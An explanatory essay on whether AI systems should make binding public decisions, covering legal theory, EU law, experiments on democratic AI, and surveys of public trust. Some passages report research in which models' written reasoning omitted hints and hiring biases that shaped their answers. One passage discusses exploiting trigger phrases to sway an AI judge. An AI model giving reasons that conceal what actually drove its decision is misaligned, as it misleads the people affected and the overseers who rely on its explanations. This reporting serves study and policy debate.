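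In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering discloses what influenced its answer. They asked each multiple-choice question once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

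Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a similar gap in hiring in 2025. When they added realistic details about the employer, the models they tested favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percent. Some models also inferred race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, so a rejected candidate who read it would have seen no reason to complain.

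Other evidence from 2025 is more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that argues for "yes" both times has fitted at least one argument to its answer. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13 percent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04 percent when it reasoned at length first. The test catches only contradictions, so a model with a steady bias would pass it. The same Claude model also usually failed to mention the hints.

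People also give reasons that did not affect their decisions, as in Posner's "official story" of judging. A model has one advantage, because an agency can keep the exact version it used and rerun the case with one fact changed, whereas a judge deciding the same case again would remember it. If a refusal letter cites only an applicant's savings, but the model's answer changes when a tester alters her name, the letter has left out a cause.

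A stated reason can protect the applicant even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision, as long as the agency is bound by it. If the agency writes that her savings exceed the limit and she proves that they don't, it should have to withdraw the refusal, whatever caused the model to produce it. This lets her contest the decision without understanding the model. It won't expose a bias hidden behind a true reason, so someone also has to test the model for bias.

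### The case for a human decision

Some lawyers conclude that people should have a right to have a human decide. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person facing a serious decision is entitled to have the decider consider her own circumstances, including those that no form anticipated.
2. Considering them properly takes moral and emotional judgement as well as data.
3. Machines cannot exercise that judgement.
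4. Human deciders can.
5. She is therefore entitled to a human decision.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms are not ready to make the emotional and moral judgements that decisions about people require, and might never be. They also argue that automation relies too much on what it can count, which changes the decision itself. An official deciding whether a parent is coping might consider how the parent talks about a bad week, while a system that has only attendance records would in effect measure how many appointments the parent missed.

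Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and offering reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individualized enough, and that automation harms society more widely, especially by changing who holds power. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. One difficulty is that people design the system and choose its data, so every machine decision already involves humans. In his view, the dispute is about when they are involved.

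Accuracy can also be a reason against human decisions. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city dropped the tool in 2018 and went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The decisions were about pipes, not people with a right to a hearing, so the case is not evidence about participation, but residents were worse off with the less accurate method.

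The fourth premise is the weakest. The officials and judges in the Dutch affair were human, and for years they gave too little weight to the parents' circumstances. A right to a human decision doesn't guarantee that the human will have the time, authority or willingness to listen.

Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality which courts can enforce. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* recasts this as a right to the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Huq says institutions should not use machines where there is no suitable outcome to predict, as when no records track how well employees do their jobs, or where a decision involves moral judgement. He therefore concedes a good part of the second and third premises. In the late-appeals example, deciding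 whether refusal would be "unjust" is a moral judgement, so by his account an officer should make it.

He was writing about predictive tools that need many similar past cases, and he left out much of what courts settle by trial. Language models have made that boundary less clear, because they can read a claimant's letter about a circumstance that no form anticipated and respond to it. This weakens the third premise. But the experiments in which models enforced harsh rules almost without exception suggest that a model able to read about a hardship may still not give it proper weight.

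Huq also doubts that individual appeals are the best remedy. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines parents, most of them wealthy, appealing against low grades their children deserved, and fallible human reviewers granting some of the appeals. Suppose a system gives 50 pupils grades that are too low. Ten of them appeal and eight succeed. Another 100 pupils, who deserved their low grades, also appeal and 20 succeed, so the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 62. Huq concludes that review should examine the tool's overall performance and how to improve it, as well as single cases.

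Robodebt supports his view, since a tribunal that corrected one debt at a time left the scheme running. But a review of overall performance may come too late for a claimant who has lost her home. An agency can address both problems by reopening individual cases, checking a random sample that includes people who did not appeal, and suspending a rule when the same fault recurs.

The case for a right to a human decision is strongest at the appeal stage. If independent tests show that a system makes fewer and less harmful mistakes than officials do, requiring an official to make the first decision would hurt the people the right is supposed to protect. A claimant who argues that the system or its rule overlooked something has a better case for a human, because the same model may repeat the omission. The human reviewer may also miss it. Solove and Matsumi warn that people often review algorithmic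 output badly, and Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises laws that depend on such review.

### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), goes further than Huq and argues that an AI could properly serve as a judge. He would assess it by its results, regardless of whether the process behind them counts as intelligent. In his Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill, a program competes against, for example, ten average performers on ten tasks. A panel of experts rates all the work without knowing which is the machine's, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. The comparison has to be with the people the program would replace, so a program meant for the Supreme Court would compete against experienced appellate judges.

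For questions of law, the panel would judge how persuasive each opinion is. Volokh reasons that a program able to write persuasive briefs could write one for each possible result and then choose the most persuasive. If the program's argument convinces the experts, they have concluded that its result is correct. He proposes a different test for findings of fact.

He would have an AI program first draft opinions for human judges. If the judges consistently adopted its drafts, it could begin to decide cases itself. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is at roughly the drafting stage. Even if the association published how often human arbitrators change the AI's drafts, a low rate wouldn't necessarily mean the drafts were good, because arbitrators might adopt them out of haste.

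The test's great strength is that it holds machines to the standard of actual judges, who are sometimes prejudiced, slow or careless. Volokh expects that a program that passed would also be cheaper and quicker, which would open the courts to people who cannot afford them now. He also requires the program to give a written opinion, which people who received Robodebt notices did not get.

However, persuasiveness is a risky measure of correctness if the experts see only the opinion. An opinion that leaves out an awkward witness statement may be more convincing than one that addresses it. The panel could guard against this by reading the whole file and the losing side's best reply. Ten cases are also too few, because a program that makes an indefensible ruling in one case out of twenty would make none in ten cases about 60 percent of the time.

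Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) that an AI judge would be unacceptable even if its rulings matched a good judge's word for word. The paper imagines a "syntax monster" that uses patterns in earlier texts to predict perfectly what a human judge would write. If asked why Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, the monster could cite only those patterns, which explain where its words came from but give Tom no reason to pay. Afrouzi argues that judges in any decent legal system are expected to reach the right result for the right reasons, and that AI which works by correlation cannot rule for the right reasons.

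The thought experiment stipulates that the monster can only predict text. As with Pritchard's argument, how an actual model learned does not settle whether it has this limit. A model can also answer follow-up questions about its ruling, and a litigant can test those answers against the law. But Afrouzi's distinction matters in practice because of the research on faithfulness. If the reasons in a model's opinion persuade the panel but did not produce the ruling, the panel has approved a justification without learning what will decide the next case.

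Volokh regards hacking and the exploitation of glitches as the main practical danger. If a lawyer discovered that a certain phrase made a model favour her clients, she could use it in every case the model decided, whereas a phrase that persuades one human judge may not persuade the next. A court would have to keep testing the model after adopting it. The ability to write persuasive opinions also doesn't by itself give a model the right to bind anyone, just as a brilliant law professor has no power to sentence people.

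### What European law requires

European law has gone furthest towards a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* criticises the law for leaving open how to judge the quality of this human review.

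The right in Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which could have made it easy to avoid. In the SCHUFA case, a German credit agency gave a bank a woman's credit score, and the bank refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency would not have had to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

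In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The ruling helps people learn which factors led to a decision and what changes would reverse it, but it is less helpful if they want the company to justify using those factors.

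Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with an AI's advice. It applies to most of the uses the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help an applicant rejected by a recruiter who had only consulted a score, but it does not entitle her to a new decision.

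The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June, and the changes took effect in July. They postpone the main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits, to December 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert, the provisions with new dates include Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use such a system on them. It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86, the right to an explanation. Its chapter was due to apply from August 2026, but the article depends on the definition of high-risk systems in the postponed part. A company might therefore argue that the right does not apply yet, and people who do not know that an AI was involved are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

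Changes to Article 22 are still under negotiation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to the recital printed in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company could then treat automating a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would move the Article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change matters to a loan applicant because a bank can nearly always say that a human could have made the decision but would have cost more.

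The proposal has met resistance. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's compromise text appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a June draft report from two European Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and summaries of it by The Brussels Times and the Society for Computers & Law mention no change to Article 22. Talks will begin once the Parliament has its own position. Until the two agree, the existing Article and the court's readings of it remain in force.

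The United States has no general equivalent. The closest ruling Huq discusses is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. A judge there must have other grounds for the decision, but a defendant may find it hard to prove that the score was decisive.

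## The public good and the authority to decide

An AI system could decide more accurately than officials do, give everyone reasons and a route of appeal, and still lack the authority, or right, to make decisions that bind people. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe she is ill, while a speed limit gives a driver a duty to slow down even if he thinks the road is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) classes the doctor as a theoretical authority and a political body that sets such a limit as a practical authority.

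*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) separates authority from legitimacy. A state has authority if its commands create moral duties, and legitimacy if it is morally permitted to issue and enforce them. A housing agency needs both. A family it turns away should have a duty not to break into the empty flat, and the agency should be entitled to evict them if they do.

### The case for obeying the better judge

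The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the strongest argument that better decisions can confer authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that another person normally has authority over her if she would act better on the reasons she already has by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself.

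Suppose a river is rising, and an agency orders the residents of one street to leave by the north road at six o'clock. A resident already has reasons to reach safety and to avoid blocking other people's escape. The agency has river gauges and traffic data that she lacks, so she will do better by obeying. Raz adds that the order replaces her own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh. If the agency picks the right road 95 times in 100 and she picks it 80 times, she would be wrong 20 times instead of 5 if she overrode the agency whenever she disagreed.

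This reasoning applies whether or not the agency is human. If an AI system allocated emergency housing better than officials could, refusing on principle to follow it would leave some people on the street. Raz also considered the ability to coordinate people a major source of political authority, and a system that processes all the applications together may coordinate better than a hundred caseworkers.

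On Raz's account, authority covers only the people who would do better by obeying, and only the matters on which they would. It also doesn't extend to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose a man's friends better than he does, but he should still choose them himself. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* examines a further condition, that people must be able to know the authority is legitimate.

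Stephen Darwall objects that an investment adviser has no standing to demand obedience, even if her client would do better by following every instruction. Raz could reply that the client is free not to pursue the extra money. That reply doesn't extend to housing, because nobody can do without it. Nathan Adams would add a requirement that an authority be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. A public agency that runs an AI system can meet this requirement, but the authority then belongs to the agency, not the software.

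Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz's account cannot convincingly explain why democratic decisions have authority. A tax law seems to bind even an economist who could have designed a better one.

### Knowing best and being in charge

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them. He denies that their knowledge gives them the right to rule, and calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the surgeon's skill. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

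Estlund himself requires a political justification to be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule another, but a mistaken view can still qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because they could reasonably doubt that he knew it.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better claim to rule than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming the democratic conclusion it was meant to support. Caplan's point about numbers doesn't apply to Estlund's view, which does not rest on numbers, or on fairness alone. If fairness were enough, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since it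 treats everyone equally by giving no one any influence over the result.

He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials tend to convict the guilty and free the innocent. Democratic laws similarly bind people because democratic procedure does better than chance, and because it is the most accurate procedure that all qualified points of view could accept, though more accurate ones may exist that some could not accept.

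Whether an AI system could pass Estlund's test depends on the kind of expertise claimed for it. Anyone can check a record of flood predictions, and after enough correct ones it becomes unreasonable to doubt that the system can predict which roads will flood. But reasonable people will keep disputing any claim that it can tell which family most deserves a home, because no record of outcomes can settle what makes a family deserving.

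### Power that people can understand

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher extends Estlund's worry from experts to algorithms. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by restricting both. He gives the example of Amazon warehouses in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. This method wastes less, and the workers know its purpose, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's help.

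Danaher does not recommend dismantling such systems. He thinks they could help understaffed tax agencies find evaders, and that careful design might make them less biased than officials. But he doubts that human review would remove the threat, because reviewers cannot check a system they cannot interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, the public would be ruled by experts instead of algorithms.

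Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is more hopeful. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Anyone who governs with such power must show what justifies its use, how they keep it within proper limits, and who authorised them to hold it. While the previous section dealt with reasons given to the person affected, Lazar argues that those who govern owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, because its members have to judge whether to go on authorising them.

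Lazar gives the example of a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, a constable orders a resident to pick up some litter. She cannot tell whether he is a real constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority over her.

Lazar requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out which rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who is responsible for it. He does not require anyone to explain every calculation inside the model. Robodebt supports this standard, because a clear public explanation of its averaging rule would have exposed the fault. Danaher's worry is harder to answer for a language model, which may follow no rule that anyone can state. Twin tests help, but they reveal only the influences that testers thought to check.

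Some people object that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a patient would choose an effective drug that nobody understands over a weaker one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials and trusted doctors whose interests match their patients'. These are often missing when governments use AI. No trial can check a decision to jail a defendant, and an agency under pressure to cut spending does not share a claimant's interests.

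### An official nobody can remove

Imagine a city that puts an AI official in charge of allocating its public housing. The official's allocations are always right by the city's stated criteria. Nobody can question its decisions or remove it from office.

Raz's thesis seems to favour the arrangement. Residents have reason to want homes to go to the right people, and they would achieve this better by obeying the official than by arguing with it. But they must also be able to know that its authority is legitimate, and they cannot easily learn that an official is always right if they may not question it. Raz could accept the official more readily if outside auditors checked its allocations, but he would still have to ask whether its criteria match the reasons that apply. If the criteria leave out domestic violence, the official can follow them perfectly and still send a woman back to a violent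 partner.

Estlund would deny that a perfect record gives the official the authority to decide. He could accept its allocations as binding, even on families who lose out, if a democratic procedure had set up the arrangement and citizens could still change it. Danaher would count the correct allocations in its favour but object that residents can neither take part in the decisions nor follow the reasoning. If the official merely added up published points, residents could follow the reasoning, and only Danaher's objection about participation would remain.

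Lazar says the official may have a justified purpose, but nobody can hold it to account and citizens cannot withdraw their authorisation. He argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, simply because he is a dictator.

Suppose the city now lets applicants challenge decisions, opens the system to auditors and allows the elected council to replace it. Most of the objections no longer apply, but the council now has the authority and the AI acts on its behalf. The council might replace an excellent system with a worse one, as Flint did with its tool for finding defective pipes, and a family could spend the winter in a hostel as a result. A follower of Raz can fairly object that this is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of a principle. The best answer is that criteria go out of date. Rents rise and new kinds of hardship appear, so a system that nobody can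 question will keep correctly applying criteria that have become wrong.

### Who decides what the public good is

If the city tells the system to serve the public good instead of choosing criteria, people will still disagree about what that requires, and often their disagreement won't be about facts. Suppose the city has one flat and three applicants. Amira sleeps in her car. Bruno and his wife are ill and live in a damp room, though the flat would solve only part of their problem. Chloe and her four children share two rooms. The city scores each household's need out of ten. To estimate total benefit, it scores how much the flat would improve each person's life and adds up the scores.

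| | Need | Years waiting | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 9 | 1 | 8 (1 person × 8) |
| Bruno | 7 | 6 | 6 (2 people × 3) |
| Chloe | 5 | 3 | 15 (5 people × 3) |

Amira has the greatest need, Bruno has waited longest, and Chloe's family would benefit most from the flat. Each criterion has a moral argument behind it. Choosing by need favours the worst off, choosing by waiting time rewards people who took their turn, and choosing by total benefit helps as many people as much as possible.

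Counting the criteria on which each applicant does better does not help. Amira beats Bruno on need and benefit, Bruno beats Chloe on need and waiting time, and Chloe beats Amira on waiting time and benefit. Whoever gets the flat, another applicant beats that person on two of the three criteria. Majority voting produces the same cycle if three equal-sized groups of residents each favour a different criterion. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

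A points formula avoids the circle, but the winner then depends on the weights. Suppose the city divides each figure by the highest in its column, so that each criterion has a maximum of 1, and adds the results. With equal weights, Bruno wins with 2.18 points, against 2.06 for Chloe and 1.70 for Amira. If the city doubles the weight on total benefit, Chloe wins. If it instead quadruples the weight on need, Amira wins. A more capable system could estimate need and benefit more accurately, but better estimates would not determine what the weights should be.

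Somebody chooses an AI system's objective, often without a public vote. Lazar points out that the head of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could tell its engineers to use a different understanding of fairness and so influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. No individual previously had that power outside the proper legislative and judicial processes.

### Building collective judgement into AI

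Developers can try to learn an objective from the people affected instead of choosing one themselves. Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), using an investment game for groups of four. One player started each round with 10 coins and the other three with an equal number each, from 2 to 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a redistribution scheme then shared it out.

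Suppose the richer player contributes 4 of her 10 coins and the three others each contribute the only 2 they have. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16. An equal split gives everyone 4. A split in proportion to coins contributed gives the richer player 6.4 and the others 3.2 each. A split in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed gives her about 1.9 and the others about 4.7 each.

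The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how real people had played and voted, then trained an AI to design a scheme that would win those players' votes. New participants played ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under one of the three schemes just described, then voted on which to use in a further round. The AI's scheme won a majority of the votes against each of the three. It mostly rewarded people according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, and returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half.

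The experiment shows that an AI can find a policy that people prefer after trying it, at least in a simple game. But Koster and colleagues chose winning votes as the AI's objective, and three poorer players make a majority in a group of four, so the policy can succeed at the richer player's expense. They acknowledged the danger of a tyranny of the majority and said that their results did not support government by AI.

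In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained a system to write statements that a divided group could endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question about British public policy. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions using a voting rule that can produce a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

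The 5,734 participants in the research preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements incorporated minority criticisms while respecting the majority's position. The researchers replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

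The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write good statements, so the results do not show that the system would outperform professional mediators. The system also did not check facts, and a group can agree on a false statement. Its statements were not binding. A wording that both tenants and landlords accept, such as "housing should be fair and affordable", may leave out what they disagree about.

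Later projects have moved in both directions. In 2025 Koster and colleagues published a second study, in which an AI learned to manage a shared resource so that players kept contributing to it. The researchers studied what the AI did and built a similar scheme that people could understand, which players preferred to the original. This gives Lazar's argument some experimental support, since making the scheme understandable did not make it less popular in that game. The same year, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation about the area's future. They submitted and voted on ideas, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarised where they agreed. Local leaders were free to ignore the result.

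### Who can change the system

Even a system that has learned its values from the public is controlled by a government or company that can change it, so anyone who trusts the system must also trust whoever controls it. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system's instructions. That change was obvious enough that users noticed it within hours, but a small shift in how a system that allocates housing weighs need might go unnoticed for years.

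Some companies now publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the company's rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those above instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Such documents let outsiders tell a malfunction from intended behaviour and object to what a company intends. Lazar called an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution a positive step, but noted that it was still unclear how Claude applied it.

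Publishing a model's rules doesn't prove that the model follows them, and broad principles leave many cases open. A document could include both "help the worst off" and "treat people equally" without settling whether Amira or Bruno gets the flat. Publishing the rules also doesn't give the public a say in changing them. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed its rules in response to some of their views, but the company chose which views to act on.

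A council that buys such a system can keep more control by setting the criteria itself, forbidding changes without its approval and testing each new version on old cases. It also needs a practical way to switch suppliers, because a right to dismiss the company is of little use if the council can't house anyone without that company. Governments need similar limits, because a minister could order a change as quietly as a company could. Someone at the supplier or the ministry who can quadruple the weight on need overnight can give the flat to Amira instead of Bruno without any councillor voting on it.

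## What people say they would let AI decide

A council that let an AI system allocate its housing would also need residents to accept the results. Surveys can help it predict their reaction, although public acceptance alone would not give the system a right to decide. Recent results seem to conflict. Few Americans would let AI decide who gets a job or a loan, yet in one international survey twice as many people trusted their chatbot as trusted elected officials.

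### The final decision

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University researchers, surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients go first for a medical procedure. More would accept AI as an adviser, including 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 percent would give AI no part in it.

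The share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in November 2024 to 72 percent in the 2026 survey, but this doesn't seem to have made people more willing to hand over decisions. ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025) gives similar figures for New Jersey a year earlier, when 7 to 9 percent of residents would have let AI make the final decision in the same five areas. This is only weak evidence that views have held steady, because one state may not represent the whole country.

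People also strongly resist letting AI make legal and political decisions. In a Johns Hopkins University poll in spring 2026, 81 percent of respondents had little or no trust in AI to decide a court case. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites national surveys from Germany and the Netherlands in which people considered legal uses of AI particularly risky and gave them little approval. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a survey of 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. In both countries, people were more willing to let AI help members of parliament decide than to let it decide in their place.

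The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked about government in its 2025 trust survey. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes if they used AI in future. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confident and gives these averages across member countries:

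| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Thirty-five percent of respondents were confident of fair treatment, about a quarter chose the midpoint or said they did not know, and roughly 40 percent were not confident. People who trusted public institutions tended to be more hopeful about government use of AI, so the answers partly reflect what people think of the government that would run the system.

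### Checking the chatbot figures

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven survey rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37 percent agree AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 percent of participants in the fourth round, held in 2025, trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 percent said the same of elected officials. These appear to be separate ratings rather than a choice between the two, so they don't show that 58 percent trust chatbots more than officials. The share who trusted only their chatbot could be anywhere from 30 percent, if everyone who trusted officials also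 trusted their chatbot, to 58 percent, if nobody trusted both. Finding out how many people trust chatbots more would require comparing each person's two answers.

That round also produced an unusually high figure. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three rounds from March to August 2025 and reports that 50 percent of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. That is still well above the 28 percent for elected officials, so it is fair to conclude that more participants trusted chatbots.

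The 37 percent figure is more reliable because the project asked about the comparison directly and got similar answers each time. In its ninth round, with 1,103 participants from 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6 percent agreed. But only 3.7 percent of all participants wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. Another 8.4 percent wanted a human to make them, while 49.7 percent preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them.

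Many people who think AI could decide better do not want it to decide. When participants in the ninth round were asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6 percent still thought it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Like Estlund, these people don't accept that knowing more gives someone authority over others.

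### Why the answers differ

People's answers depend on what AI is compared with. Politicians set a low standard, and did so before the current chatbots existed. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans in one survey would rather have AI make policy decisions than politicians. This may reflect frustration with politicians more than confidence in software. In the Collective Intelligence Project's rankings, family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots.

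The role people imagine for the AI also matters. If an AI refuses someone's claim, they can't ignore the decision as they could ignore bad advice from a chatbot. In the Rutgers survey, 46 percent expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but fewer than one in ten would give it the final say on any of the five decisions. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap.

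People also want to keep control when an AI system acts for them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten participants preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes tasks such as handling money, even if asking makes the systems slower. According to Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026), the share of people willing to let AI act on its own fell from roughly 30 percent to just over 22 percent within a year.

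Trust in a tool can also differ from trust in its maker. In the Collective Intelligence Project's data, 55 percent trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 percent trusted AI companies. Part of this gap may come from the wording. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that participants rated chatbots on whether they act in the participants' best interests, but companies on whether they "do what is right". A customer might believe that a company's product serves her well but that the company treats its workers or the environment badly.

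Some participants gave the simpler reason that a chatbot has no agenda or ambition of its own. That is a poor reason to trust the chatbot while distrusting the company, because the company can give it an agenda by changing its training or instructions. Someone could reasonably hold both attitudes if outside checks prevented the company from doing that. But in a survey cited by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, only 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. This was the lowest share in any country surveyed, and the average was 54 percent.

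Finally, the surveys reached different people. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited its ninth-round participants through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research. Two-thirds were under 35, and the group was more urban and more active online than the general population. The project called its sample globally representative in its 2025 report, but cautioned in its account of the ninth round that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. The OECD used representative samples in 33 member countries. Rutgers set quotas and reweighted its answers to match the US population, but it also drew on people who had volunteered for online surveys, and they may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

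American polls suggest how much the choice of participants could matter. In March, only 21 percent of US adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they could trust AI-generated information "most of the time" or "almost all of the time". Youth alone is unlikely to explain the more favourable answers in the international sample, since Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 believed AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier. The mix of countries and the kind of person who joins an online panel are more likely explanations.

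### The views of benefit claimants

National averages can hide the opinions of the people a system would affect most. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, run by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics. Participants chose whether benefit claims should be handled by human administrators, with a wait of, for example, eight weeks, or by a faster AI system with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim.

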